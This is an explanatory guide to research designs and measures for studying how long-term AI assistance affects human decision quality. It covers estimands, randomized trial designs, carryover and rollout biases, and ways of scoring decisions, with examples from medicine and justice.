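# How to study the long-run effects of AI assistance on human decision quality

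## The question and the basic ideas behind a credible answer

AI assistance is help from an AI system with a decision that a person still makes. For example, a radiologist might read a scan after software has marked a suspicious patch, or a lawyer might ask a chatbot whether a clause will stand up in court. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on such help, and on average people do better with it than without it. That average doesn't show how well the same people will decide after a year of such help, either with the AI or without it.

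Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), a medium-sized gap. Results varied widely between experiments, smaller experiments reported larger gains, and the outcomes included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their estimates do not establish what happens to learning or skill over the longer term.

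In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people using AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. So people were not getting all they could out of the combination. With a year of practice, they might learn to use the AI better, but they might also stop checking it.

### What counts as assistance, and as a good decision

Forms of assistance differ in how much work they leave to the person. An alert draws a nurse's attention to a falling blood pressure, but the nurse still has to find the cause. Advice suggests an option, such as admitting the patient. A draft is nearly finished work for the person to edit. A full answer provides the conclusion and the reasons, so the person only has to check them. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of physicians used AI for summaries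 of research and standards of care, 19% for draft replies to patients and 17% for help with diagnosis.

It also matters when an assistant gives its answer. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes testing two versions of a fact-checking assistant that give the same verdict and explanation. The answer-first version opens with the verdict. The evidence-first version shows the evidence and has users record their own judgment before they see the verdict, so they do part of the work themselves. A year of using one version could plausibly have different effects from a year of using the other, so a finding about "AI" that doesn't specify when users saw the answer is hard to apply elsewhere.

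Decision quality is how good a person's choices are by a stated standard. The standard may be correctness, the outcome, expert review, or calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Decision quality is separate from speed and from satisfaction with the tool. A loan officer who clears twice as many files with the same error rate is more productive, but her decisions are no better.

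### Four claims that people run together

People who say that AI makes judgment better or worse may mean any of these:

- People decide better today with the AI than without it.
- After long use, people still decide better with the AI than they would have done without it.
- Long use makes people decide better, or worse, when the AI is not available.
- People have lost a skill that they once had.

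The pooled experiments mainly measure the current gain from AI assistance. That gain may grow or shrink as people's habits and the tools change. Over several months, a doctor may learn which of the AI's suggestions to distrust, or may start accepting all of them without checking. Either change would affect her assisted performance, meaning how well she decides while the AI is available, but an experiment lasting one afternoon would not detect it.

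Unassisted performance is how well the same people decide when the AI is not available. Using an assistant could raise or lower it, because people may absorb the reasoning from hundreds of good explanations but probably won't if they only copy the answers. Measuring the effect also requires a comparison group. Suppose two groups of trainee loan officers each judge 60 files in 100 correctly at the start. After a year, in a test without AI, the group that trained with an assistant gets 66 right and the group that trained without one gets 72. Training with the assistant led to six fewer correct decisions per hundred than ordinary practice, even though both groups improved. Trattner makes the same point about fact-checking: a group can do worse than people who practised actively even if its own performance hasn't declined. The same group might appear to have benefited if compared with people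 who had no practice at all.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, so poor unassisted performance alone does not establish it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes two cases that show the difference. In one, accountants had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. Once the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In the other, the AI company Anthropic set 52 software engineers a coding task and gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the rest. The quiz measured learning, not decision quality, and the assisted group's lower score reflected knowledge they had failed to gain. Refresher practice might restore the accountants' skills, while the engineers would need a different way of learning in the first place.

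### An old worry, and why it presses now

The idea that help erodes skill is much older than chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on industrial control rooms to argue that automation removes the practice operators need when it fails. Physical skills fade with disuse, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have, and she noted that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in thinking. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with parts of the automation removed. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, but their navigation was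 much weaker. Without the flight management computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Pilots also noticed instrument failures far more reliably than they diagnosed them. Casner and colleagues describe a similar split in a 1971 study of pilots who had stopped flying for four months. This pattern is a concern because professional judgment has more in common with navigation than with moving a control yoke. But the 2014 study did not test the same pilots earlier or include a group that had flown without automation, so it cannot show how much of the weakness automation caused.

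Many professionals now expect something similar to happen in their own fields. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned that AI would lead to a loss of skills. Far more were somewhat or very concerned about current students and residents (70%) than about themselves (28%), though the latter figure rose to 35% among physicians with less than ten years in practice. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses are concerned about deskilling, but the company has a stake in the subject because it sells decision support to clinicians. Diagnostic Imaging reports a much lower figure, 39%, from another health-care survey. Much of the difference probably comes from how each survey worded the question.

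Outside medicine, Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) found that 48% of professionals in fields such as law, tax and audit feared that AI would negatively affect the development of independent judgment. The survey covered more than 1,800 people in 62 countries, according to the company's article about it, *Future of Professionals 2026* (2026). Lawyers expected newcomers to need 1.7 years longer to develop trusted judgment, while tax professionals expected them to need a year less. Both groups could be right about their own field, but these are forecasts, and none of the surveys tested anyone's decisions.

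Researchers also have a practical reason to start soon, because a long-run study needs people who still work without AI, and they are getting scarce. Each year there are fewer chances to measure a profession's unassisted skill before the tools arrive. The share of physicians who told the American Medical Association that their practice had no AI in use fell from 34% in 2024 to 19% in 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026) reports that repeated daily use among physicians rose from 10% to 38% in a single year.

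### What it takes to show that the AI made the difference

An invented example will help explain the basic terms. A group of hospitals employs 200 nurses who sort arriving patients by urgency. In January, 100 of them get an AI assistant. In December, all 200 judge the same 100 new cases without the assistant.

Potential outcomes are the results that one person would have under each alternative. A nurse might get 80 cases right after a year with the assistant and 84 after a year without it, so the assistant's effect on her is four fewer correct cases. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because she lives through only one of the two years. Researchers have to use other nurses' results in place of the one she is missing, and it is hard to find nurses who are suitable for that comparison.

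Random assignment solves most of that by using chance, such as a coin toss, to decide who gets the assistant. If the nurses chose for themselves, the most eager might volunteer, or the ones who were struggling, and their December scores would partly reflect differences that already existed in January. With random assignment, the groups differ at the outset only by luck, which statistical methods can account for.

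The control group is the people who go without the treatment or receive a stated alternative, here the 100 nurses with no assistant. Their results show how scores would have changed over the year anyway, for example because of new guidelines or more experience. Before-and-after comparisons can't separate such changes from the effect of the treatment. The much-discussed colonoscopy study, in which doctors' unassisted detection of precancerous growths fell after an AI tool arrived, has this limitation.

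Now suppose that 30 of the 100 nurses with the assistant never open it. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people used the tool, so those 30 stay in the average. If the assistant lowers each user's score by four cases and has no effect on the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 70% of four, a loss of 2.8 cases. Dropping the 30 would recover the larger number, but the two groups would no longer differ by luck alone, because nurses who ignore the software may be the most confident ones. Hospital managers also have to consider what happens if they hand the tool out, and the diluted figure estimates that. Trattner lists further conditions for reading such a difference as an effect: one person's assignment must not change another's results, and researchers must measure nearly everyone at the end or have a defensible way of handling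 the gaps.

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate. If the nurses' scores have a standard deviation of 12 cases, a trial of this size that found a loss of 2.8 cases would have a 95% interval running from a loss of about 6.1 to a gain of about 0.5. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, but that doesn't show that the assistant does no harm, because the result is just as compatible with a loss of five cases in a hundred as with no loss. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled gain of 0.53 has a much narrower interval, 0.45 to 0.61, because it draws on many more results. That interval is for the average across experiments, and the effect in any one workplace could lie well outside it.

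A standardized effect size expresses results from different scales in a common unit. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For the nurses it is 2.8 divided by 12, or 0.23 in the direction of harm. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, their 0.53 means the average person with AI scores higher than about 70% of people without it.

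Because the common unit depends on how much scores vary, the same loss of 2.8 cases would give a d of 0.47 among nurses whose scores varied half as much. The harm would look twice as large, although the number of misjudged patients had not changed. A trial should report the plain difference alongside the standardized one, since a hospital deciding whether to keep the tool needs to know how many patients its nurses will misjudge.

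## Which effect a study estimates, and which design can reach it

In the invented hospital trial, all 200 nurses took the December test without the assistant. If the nurses who had used it all year had kept it for the test, the trial would have measured a different effect and might have shown a gain instead of a loss. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. Stating an estimand means specifying the people, the comparison, the outcome and when the outcome is measured.

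### Past use and present access

Trattner defines two estimands for people who check claims with AI, and both carry over to other decisions. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) concerns past use. Take a person's score on new cases, some time later and without AI. Call it Y(c) if she practised in way c, for example with an AI assistant, and Y(k) if she did some alternative k instead. Then

ETE = E[Y(c) − Y(k)]

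where E means the average over the people and cases of interest. A plainer name is the later unassisted effect: the difference that past AI use makes to performance on new cases without AI, relative to a named alternative. Trattner's full definition also fixes the delay before the test, how closely the new cases resemble the old ones, any tests in between, and which other resources people may use. A fact-checker with a search engine and one with nothing but her memory are showing different abilities, even though both are working without AI.

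The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) concerns present access. Everyone has the same history c, and only the presence of the AI varies, with 1 for available and 0 for unavailable:

TRC = E[Y(c, 1) − Y(c, 0)]

This is the availability effect, the difference that access to the AI makes to current performance. Despite Trattner's label, it doesn't measure skill loss. Suppose nurses at each of two hospitals get 80 cases in 100 right without help. One hospital buys an assistant that raises their score to 85, and the other buys one that raises it to 95. The availability effect is 5 points at the first hospital and 15 at the second, even though the nurses are equally skilled and none have lost any skill. A wide gap can come from a high assisted score, a low unassisted score or both, so Trattner asks researchers to report the two averages as well as the difference.

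Researchers also have to randomize when the AI is present. Trattner describes a study of 552 American adults in which two groups practised with different versions of an AI fact-checker and then judged eight more claims, the first four with AI and the last four without. Accuracy was 19.4 points higher with AI in one group and 27.7 points higher in the other. But the unassisted claims always came last, when people had had more practice and were perhaps more tired, so neither figure isolates the effect of having the AI available.

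### How the comparator changes the verdict

In Trattner's hypothetical example, people judge new claims without AI some time after practising. Those who practised with AI get 70% right, those who practised actively without it get 70%, and those who did an unrelated activity get 60%. The availability effect among the AI users is 20 points.

The AI helps people a good deal while they use it, but its effect on their later unassisted performance is zero compared with active practice. Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan". Compared with no practice, the same tool improves the same people's later unassisted performance by 10 points. Both results are correct, so a company selling the tool and a critic could each report the trial accurately while quoting different effects.

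As with the trainee loan officers, only a comparable test at the start can show whether anyone improved or got worse.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point to the same problem in research on students. Some studies compare AI with human tutors, note-taking or well-run active classes, so they measure its effect relative to those alternatives rather than to business as usual. A disappointing result against an excellent tutor may be a poor guide to how AI affects students who have no tutor.

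For people at work, the natural comparison is usually the job as they would do it without the assistant. A nurse without an assistant still sorts patients all day, which is active practice, so a control group with no practice would make the tool look better than it is. A no-practice control group makes more sense for members of the public who would otherwise never check a claim. If the control group sees the right answer after every case, it has a better chance to learn than most professionals do, which will make practice with AI look worse by comparison.

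Trattner's proposed trial therefore has four groups. One uses the answer-first version of the AI, and another uses the evidence-first version. The third practises without AI, and the fourth spends the same time on something unrelated. A smaller trial can omit a group, but it then can't support the conclusion that depended on that group.

### Assisted performance after long use

Employers mostly care about a third quantity, which is how well people decide with the AI after months of using it, compared with how well they would have decided had it never arrived. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this the global effect and show how it relates to the others. Their definitions are easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the nurses would average these scores out of 100 in December:

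| | Assistant available in the test | No assistant in the test |
|---|---|---|
| After a year with the assistant | 90 | 80 |
| After a year without it | 88 | 84 |

The global effect is 90 minus 84, a gain of six cases. Wang and Baiocchi split it into two parts. The immediate effect is what the assistant does for a nurse who has never used it (88 minus 84, a gain of four). The habituation effect is what a year of use adds (90 minus 88, a gain of two). Their "skilling effect" is the later unassisted effect measured against never having had the assistant, which here is 80 minus 84, a loss of four.

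Among the nurses who have used the assistant all year, the availability effect is 90 minus 80, or ten cases, which is the sum of the six-case gain and the four-case loss. If a manager switched the assistant off and scores fell by ten, past use would account for only four of those cases, though the manager might mistake the whole drop for lost skill.

Whether the hospital should keep the assistant depends on how often it is available. With these numbers, and if all errors matter equally, the hospital is better off keeping the assistant as long as it works for more than 40% of cases. The loss of unassisted skill might be acceptable to a hospital with a reliable system but not to an ambulance service that often loses its connection.

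The immediate and habituation effects can also have opposite signs. If a tool helps at first and the benefit then shrinks, people may be accepting its advice too readily, or they may have started to ignore it. Scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. If a tool hurts at first and helps later, the obvious response is to train people before they use it on real cases. Few trials can distinguish these patterns. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026, using an AI research tool whose output one of them checked by hand. Only 51 examined whether effects changed with repeated use or lingered after the assistance ended.

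### Parallel groups

A parallel-group trial keeps each person in one condition throughout. It was the most common design in the review, with 124 trials, and it is the most direct way to estimate the effects of long use. If everyone takes the final test without AI, the difference between the groups is the later unassisted effect. If the AI group keeps its AI for the test and the control group has none, the difference is the global effect. A trial can estimate both, along with the availability effect, by randomizing which of the AI group's test cases come with AI.

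The remaining number in the table, 88, is harder to get because some of the control nurses would have to use the assistant for the first time in December. After that, they could no longer serve as controls who had never used it.

Contractor and Reyes ran a small trial of this kind, but on learning rather than decisions. They allowed some of 211 undergraduates to use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic and barred the rest from using it. They then tested everyone without AI, immediately and about a week later. Only about 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, so the main comparison gives an intention-to-treat effect.

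The design depends on the control group staying away from AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an online experiment in which participants were told not to consult outside sources and their answers were saved every minute to catch sudden changes. There was still direct evidence of possible AI use in 6% of the control group, and suspicious jumps in word count in another 7%. When controls use AI, the two groups become more alike and the estimated effect usually shrinks towards zero. Keeping a control group away from AI for a year will be much harder than in a single online experiment.

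### Crossover trials and carryover

In a crossover trial, each person works both with and without AI, in random order. Each person is compared with themselves, so stable differences in ability cancel out and the trial needs fewer participants. The weakness is carryover, in which an effect of one condition persists into the next.

Suppose people get 70 cases in 100 right without AI and 80 with it, so the true gain is 10. Suppose also that using AI for a while lowers a person's later unassisted score by 6.

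| Order | First period | Second period | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 80 with AI | 64 without AI | 16 |
| AI second | 70 without AI | 80 with AI | 10 |

Averaging the last column gives a gain of 13, which is three too high because the AI's damage to people's unassisted performance appears in the trial as a benefit. If AI use had instead taught people something and raised their later unassisted scores by six, the measured gain would have been only seven, making a tool that teaches look worse than one that doesn't.

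*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the general formula. The pooled estimate equals the true effect plus half the carryover gap, which is the average carryover into the second period for people who had no AI first minus the average for people who had AI first. In the example, the gap is 0 − (−6) = 6, and half of that is the error of three. Carryover that is equal in both orders cancels out.

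Researchers often test for carryover and pool the two periods if the test finds none. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe, because under plausible conditions the test is less likely to detect carryover than a first-period comparison is to detect an AI effect of the same size. They added artificial carryover to a real survey experiment that had shown no sign of it, by lowering one group's second-period answers by 0.20 points on a three-point scale, and the test still did not detect it. They still favour crossover designs, but they want researchers to argue from the subject matter that carryover is near zero and to report how large it would have to be to overturn the result.

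That argument is often reasonable for survey questions. It is much weaker when the question is whether AI use changes people, because a carryover gap is then one of the effects under study. A washout, or break between periods, lets tiredness and passing habits fade, but it won't restore a lost skill or erase a learned one.

The first period alone is still a valid parallel-group trial, so researchers can analyze only that period and accept a less precise estimate. They can also add a group that works without AI in both periods. In the example, this group would score 70 in the second period, against 64 for the people who had just stopped using AI. The six-point difference is the later unassisted effect, which is the carryover that would otherwise have biased the trial.

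### Taking AI away from established users

As it gets harder to find people who don't use AI, researchers can start with people who do and randomly withdraw it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The control group gave up AI for a day to make the two groups' experiences more alike, so that unequal dropout and guessing the hypothesis would be less likely. The researchers measured well-being and social contact, but the design would also suit a study of decision quality. Zhao and colleagues point out that experiments that introduce AI can only show its effects on new adopters.

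Suppose both groups took a decision test on day 14. If the control group kept its AI for the test, the difference in scores would mostly be the availability effect among established users. If neither group had AI, the difference would show whether two weeks off had changed unassisted performance. Neither test would measure the effect of the previous two years of use, because nobody in the trial had spent those years without AI. People in either group who did badly might have lost a skill or never had it.

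Withdrawal studies also limit who takes part. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would accept $40 a week to go without AI, and those who depend on it most have the strongest reason to refuse.

### Assignment by case, by person or by workplace

A trial can also assign AI case by case, so that the same person sees its advice on only some cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains how to analyse such a trial, in which judges receive a risk score for only some arrested people. The two most important assumptions are that the score affects what happens to an arrested person only through the judge's decision, and that showing the score in one case does not change the judge's decision in another.

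Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt the second assumption. In the Wisconsin trial they discuss, a single judge saw the score only for even-numbered cases. People like to be consistent, so a judge who has the score half the time may ignore it, or may learn its patterns and apply them to the other half. Either way, the trial shows how the judge behaves with scores for half the cases, not with scores for all of them. Wang and Baiocchi mention that the trial's researchers tested for effects of one case on another and found none, while acknowledging that the test may have been too weak to detect them.

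A simple model from Wang and Baiocchi shows how large the error could be. In the model, people follow AI advice more readily the more of it they have seen, whether or not it is right. If a tool gives the right answer in 80% of yes-or-no cases, each additional 10 points of agreement with it adds 6 points of accuracy: 8 from good advice minus 2 from bad. Suppose seeing the advice raises agreement by 10 points at first and by 30 points once people have seen it on every case for a long time. Full rollout then improves accuracy by 18 points. A trial that shows the advice on a random half of cases builds up only half the extra habit, so agreement rises by 20 points and the measured gain in accuracy is 12 points. If people instead tire of false alarms and start ignoring the tool, the trial overstates the gain, because they tire less in the trial than they would under full use.

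Assigning advice by case is economical and suits studies of the immediate effect of advice on people who see it some of the time. It can't isolate the effect on later unassisted decisions without strong assumptions, because everyone in the trial has decided some cases with advice and some without.

Assigning AI to individuals gives each participant a clear history of AI use, but colleagues talk, share answers and copy each other's habits. In a hospital they also compete for the same beds, so an alert that sends one doctor's patient to intensive care may leave no room for another's. Assigning whole workplaces keeps most of this influence within one condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises choosing the unit of assignment according to how participants affect one another. Assigning workplaces requires a much larger trial, because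 ten clinics with several hundred staff provide far fewer independent comparisons than the same number of people assigned individually. Only 11 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review assigned groups of decision-makers.

### Staggered rollout

An employer that has already decided to buy an AI tool may refuse to leave half its offices without it, but may agree to randomize the order in which they get it. In this design, called a stepped wedge, every office starts without AI and switches over on a random date. Offices still waiting serve as the comparison for those that have switched, so the trial can estimate assisted performance after various lengths of use. The comparison disappears once the last office switches, so the evidence is weakest for the longest periods of use.

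The standard analysis assumes that the tool has its full effect at once. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, show that if the effect builds up over time, this analysis can give an answer with the wrong sign. Suppose four groups of offices switch to the AI in turn, and it adds nothing in an office's first period of use, then two correct decisions per hundred in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth. The average effect is 3.5. If lasting differences between offices make up half the variation in office averages, the formula from Kenny and colleagues gives these four effects weights of 0.9, 0.3, −0.05 and −0.15. The estimate is then −0.8, even though the AI did not reduce correct decisions in any period.

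This happens because the analysis compares the newcomers with the early offices as if the early offices had finished changing. If the early offices are still improving, the newcomers look worse by comparison. The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each length of use and then average those effects. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, 2024) shows that an analysis can also get the sign wrong by confusing length of use with calendar time, for instance when the effect depends on the season.

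An ordinary rollout can't show the later unassisted effect, because nobody stops using the tool. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some people start using the AI on staggered dates, some stop on staggered dates, some always have it and some never do. This design can estimate all four of their effects, but it leaves fewer participants in each group. In simulations where people came to follow the AI more readily, it needed roughly 175 to 3,700 decision-makers, depending on how strong the habit was, to estimate the average global effect more accurately than assignment by case. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers.

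### Randomized encouragement

When researchers can't control who uses AI, they can still randomize encouragement to use it, such as a free subscription, a training session or a weekly reminder. Suppose 70% of the encouraged staff become regular users, compared with 50% of the others, and a year later the encouraged group scores an average of one point lower on a test without AI. The encouragement changed whether 20% of people became regular users. If it affected scores only by changing who used AI, regular use lowered those people's scores by an average of five points (1 ÷ 0.2).

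*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment that used the same logic in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The experiment randomly assigned access to an AI assistant, but not all agents with access used it. Agents with higher customer ratings may have been less likely to use it, so comparing users directly with non-users could have been misleading. The study instead used the random assignment of access to estimate the effect of use.

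The method works only if the push changes how many people use AI, drives no one away from it, and affects the outcome only through AI use. A training session that teaches staff to double-check their work would fail the last condition, because it could improve the decisions of people who never open the tool. The estimate covers only people whose behaviour the push changed, which leaves out those who would have used AI anyway and those who refused it regardless. The division also widens the margin of error, which in the example grows from 1.5 points on the difference between the groups to 7.5 points on the effect of use.

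### Why a test straight after removal is hard to interpret

Several of these designs end by removing the AI and testing people, and the timing of that test affects what it measures. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning and gave them three more. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem. People who had lost the assistant solved fewer of the last three problems and skipped more of them than people who had never had it. Someone who skips a problem may well know how to solve it, so the result reflects willingness to try as well as ability.

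In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the control group its own sidebar, with worked solutions to earlier problems, and removed that too. They also corrected a rule that had excluded more weak participants from the control group than from the AI group. The gap shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations. The interruption and the exclusions probably caused part of the original gap, but because both changes were made at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

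Losing access to AI can disrupt people's working rhythm for days. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users to go without chatbots for four working days and keep diaries. The participants underestimated how long tasks would take, settled for rougher writing and put some jobs off until they could use AI again. A test during those four days could have shown worse decisions even if the participants' abilities hadn't changed. Oh and colleagues say that such difficulties should not be read as skill degradation, although all ten participants said that relying on chatbots had held back their skills.

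An immediate test can also make the AI look more helpful than it is. Someone who has just read twenty clear explanations may do well for an hour and remember little a week later. If the test repeats old cases, people can recall the AI's answers. Trattner therefore requires new cases and a delay, such as 7 to 14 days. He recommends longer follow-ups for tools that people use repeatedly at work, since a test after one week can't show that an effect lasts for months.

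If the test is delayed, researchers have to decide whether nurses will use the assistant while they wait, and hold both groups to the same rule. Nurses who go back to the assistant will face the same sudden change on the day of the test, while those who work without it will get practice that may restore what they lost. Researchers can also warn people that the AI will be gone, offer a few warm-up cases, reward accuracy and record how long people spend on each case. Because the immediate test also gives people practice, Trattner suggests randomly excusing some participants from it and estimating the delayed effect from those excused.

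For a hospital planning for an outage, though, the estimate should include the effects of surprise and lost rhythm. The hospital needs to know how nurses decide in the first hour after the screen goes blank. A test ten days later, with notice and warm-up cases, would make the outage look safer than it is. Trattner advises studying removal in simulations or on past cases when the stakes are high, so that no real patient goes without help they would normally receive.

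## Measuring the quality of decisions

In the invented hospital trial, someone had to decide which of the 100 December cases each nurse got right. The method used to judge decisions can change a study's conclusion. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) judged the same decisions in several ways and got conflicting answers.

One study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each patient, a health worker wrote a care plan, read a large language model's comments on it and then wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the treatment, so neither plan affected the patient's care.

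### Several verdicts on the same plans

For 95% of patients, the health workers reported that the comments had helped them provide better care. But they followed only about a third of the model's recommendations, and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Self-reports have this weakness whenever people judge advice, because people who can reliably tell good suggestions from bad have less need for advice. The health workers' reports of errors were also unreliable. They reported an error for only 0.5% of patients, perhaps because doing so meant extra paperwork, but 56% agreed in an exit survey that the model sometimes made errors.

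The physicians who had examined the patients rated both plans without being told which was which. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans did less than one percentage point better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out needed medication slightly less often, but they included more tests that were useless.

Three academic doctors, who had only the written notes, liked the revised plans much better. For the 59 patients whose plans both groups rated, the academic doctors found errors in 16 percentage points fewer of the revised plans than of the originals. For the treating physicians the difference was 4 points, which again could be chance. The 59 patients were not typical, since the researchers had picked cases where the original plan looked especially harmful or the two plans looked very different, but both groups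 judged the same plans. Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned high blood pressure, which the model's comments led health workers to treat differently. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known better which patients would keep up the treatment. Reviewers who read only a note also can't tell what its writer forgot to ask.

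Expert ratings also depend on how researchers present the material. For the first few weeks, a software fault always showed physicians the original plan first. Abaluck and colleagues excluded those ratings and randomized the order from then on. Physicians were harsher on whichever plan came first. The order changed how often they found an error by 2.7 points, three times the estimated effect of the AI. Physicians could also guess better than chance which plan was AI-assisted, and they rated a plan more favourably if they believed it was. Because the researchers had asked for these guesses, they could adjust for them, which hardly changed the results.

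Laboratory tests provided known answers for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, and their results didn't depend on how well a note was written. By this standard, the model's comments led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. The health workers missed about as many sick patients as before.

Only some decisions, usually the more clear-cut ones, have known answers, and simple accuracy can mislead when a condition is rare. Only 2.6% of the patients in the malaria comparison had malaria, so a health worker who assumed that nobody did would have been right 97% of the time. Researchers therefore need to count missed cases and false alarms separately, and to state in advance how much worse one is than the other.

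### Confidence and the choice not to answer

A nurse who is wrong but unsure may ask a colleague, while one who is wrong and certain probably won't. To capture that difference, researchers can ask people for probabilities and compute a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of cases, pᵢ is the probability a person gives in case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a doctor gives one patient a 90% chance of having pneumonia and another a 60% chance, and only the first has it. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so her score is their average, 0.185. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A colleague who was certain that both patients had pneumonia would score 0.5.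 If both doctors treat anyone who probably has pneumonia, they make the same decisions, so counting correct decisions would not distinguish them.

The Brier score also gives people a reason to report probabilities honestly. If the true chance is q and a person states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. The second term depends only on the cases. If a condition affects 2% of patients, a doctor who answers "2%" for everyone scores about 0.02, which looks excellent even though she hasn't distinguished patients who have the condition from those who don't. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between people who judged the same cases or equally difficult ones.

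Often the best decision is to withhold judgment. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature, and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately picked details that the AI model almost always got wrong, and from the second experiment on they showed participants its stored wrong answers. Wrong advice makes over-reliance easier to detect, because following good advice is sensible.

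In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The gap was similar when the advice appeared without being requested. One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, people got 28% of the questions right and their confidence averaged 30, so on average they were well calibrated. With AI, they got 10% right and their confidence averaged 76.

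Some participants in that experiment earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, answering makes sense only if you are more than 50% sure. Payment led people with AI to consult it a little less and raised their accuracy from 10% to 17%, but they still declined only 2% of the time, compared with 21% for people without AI. These figures work out to an average loss of 6.4 cents per question with AI and 1.3 cents without it. When a later experiment reminded people of the payment at every question, the AI group declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for the group without AI.

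The advice was wrong by design, so the fall in accuracy does not estimate AI's effect in ordinary use. If an assistant is nearly always right, people should decline to answer less often. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether willingness to say "I don't know" falls as far when the advice is usually correct.

A long-run study should let people decline to answer. If a test demands an answer to every case, researchers can't find out whether a year with an assistant has made people less willing to admit doubt. Professionals can usually order another test or ask someone senior, so the study should offer an equivalent option and set its score in advance. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining scores zero, a person should answer only when her confidence exceeds c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer loses nine points, that threshold is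 90%.

### When a decision hides its own outcome

Luck makes outcomes an imperfect standard for judging decisions, even though decisions are meant to produce good results. A patient can recover after a bad decision or die after a good one. Luck averages out over enough cases, but outcomes have a second problem that remains however many cases are studied.

If a judge releases a defendant who then misses a court hearing, everyone can see that the release went wrong, but if the judge detains him, nobody learns whether he would have attended. The decision therefore determines which outcomes researchers can observe, which they call the selective labels problem. Banks have the same problem with the loan applicants they reject. A judge could reduce missed hearings by releasing fewer people, and the data would not show which detentions were needless.

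*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Kosuke Imai and co-authors, presents a way around this problem, using the Wisconsin trial in which a judge saw a risk score in a random half of cases. The judge chose between release on a signed promise to return and cash bail, which some defendants can't pay. Release counts as a mistake if the person is then arrested for a new crime. Bail counts as a mistake if the person would not have been arrested for a new crime after release on a signed promise, which nobody can observe.

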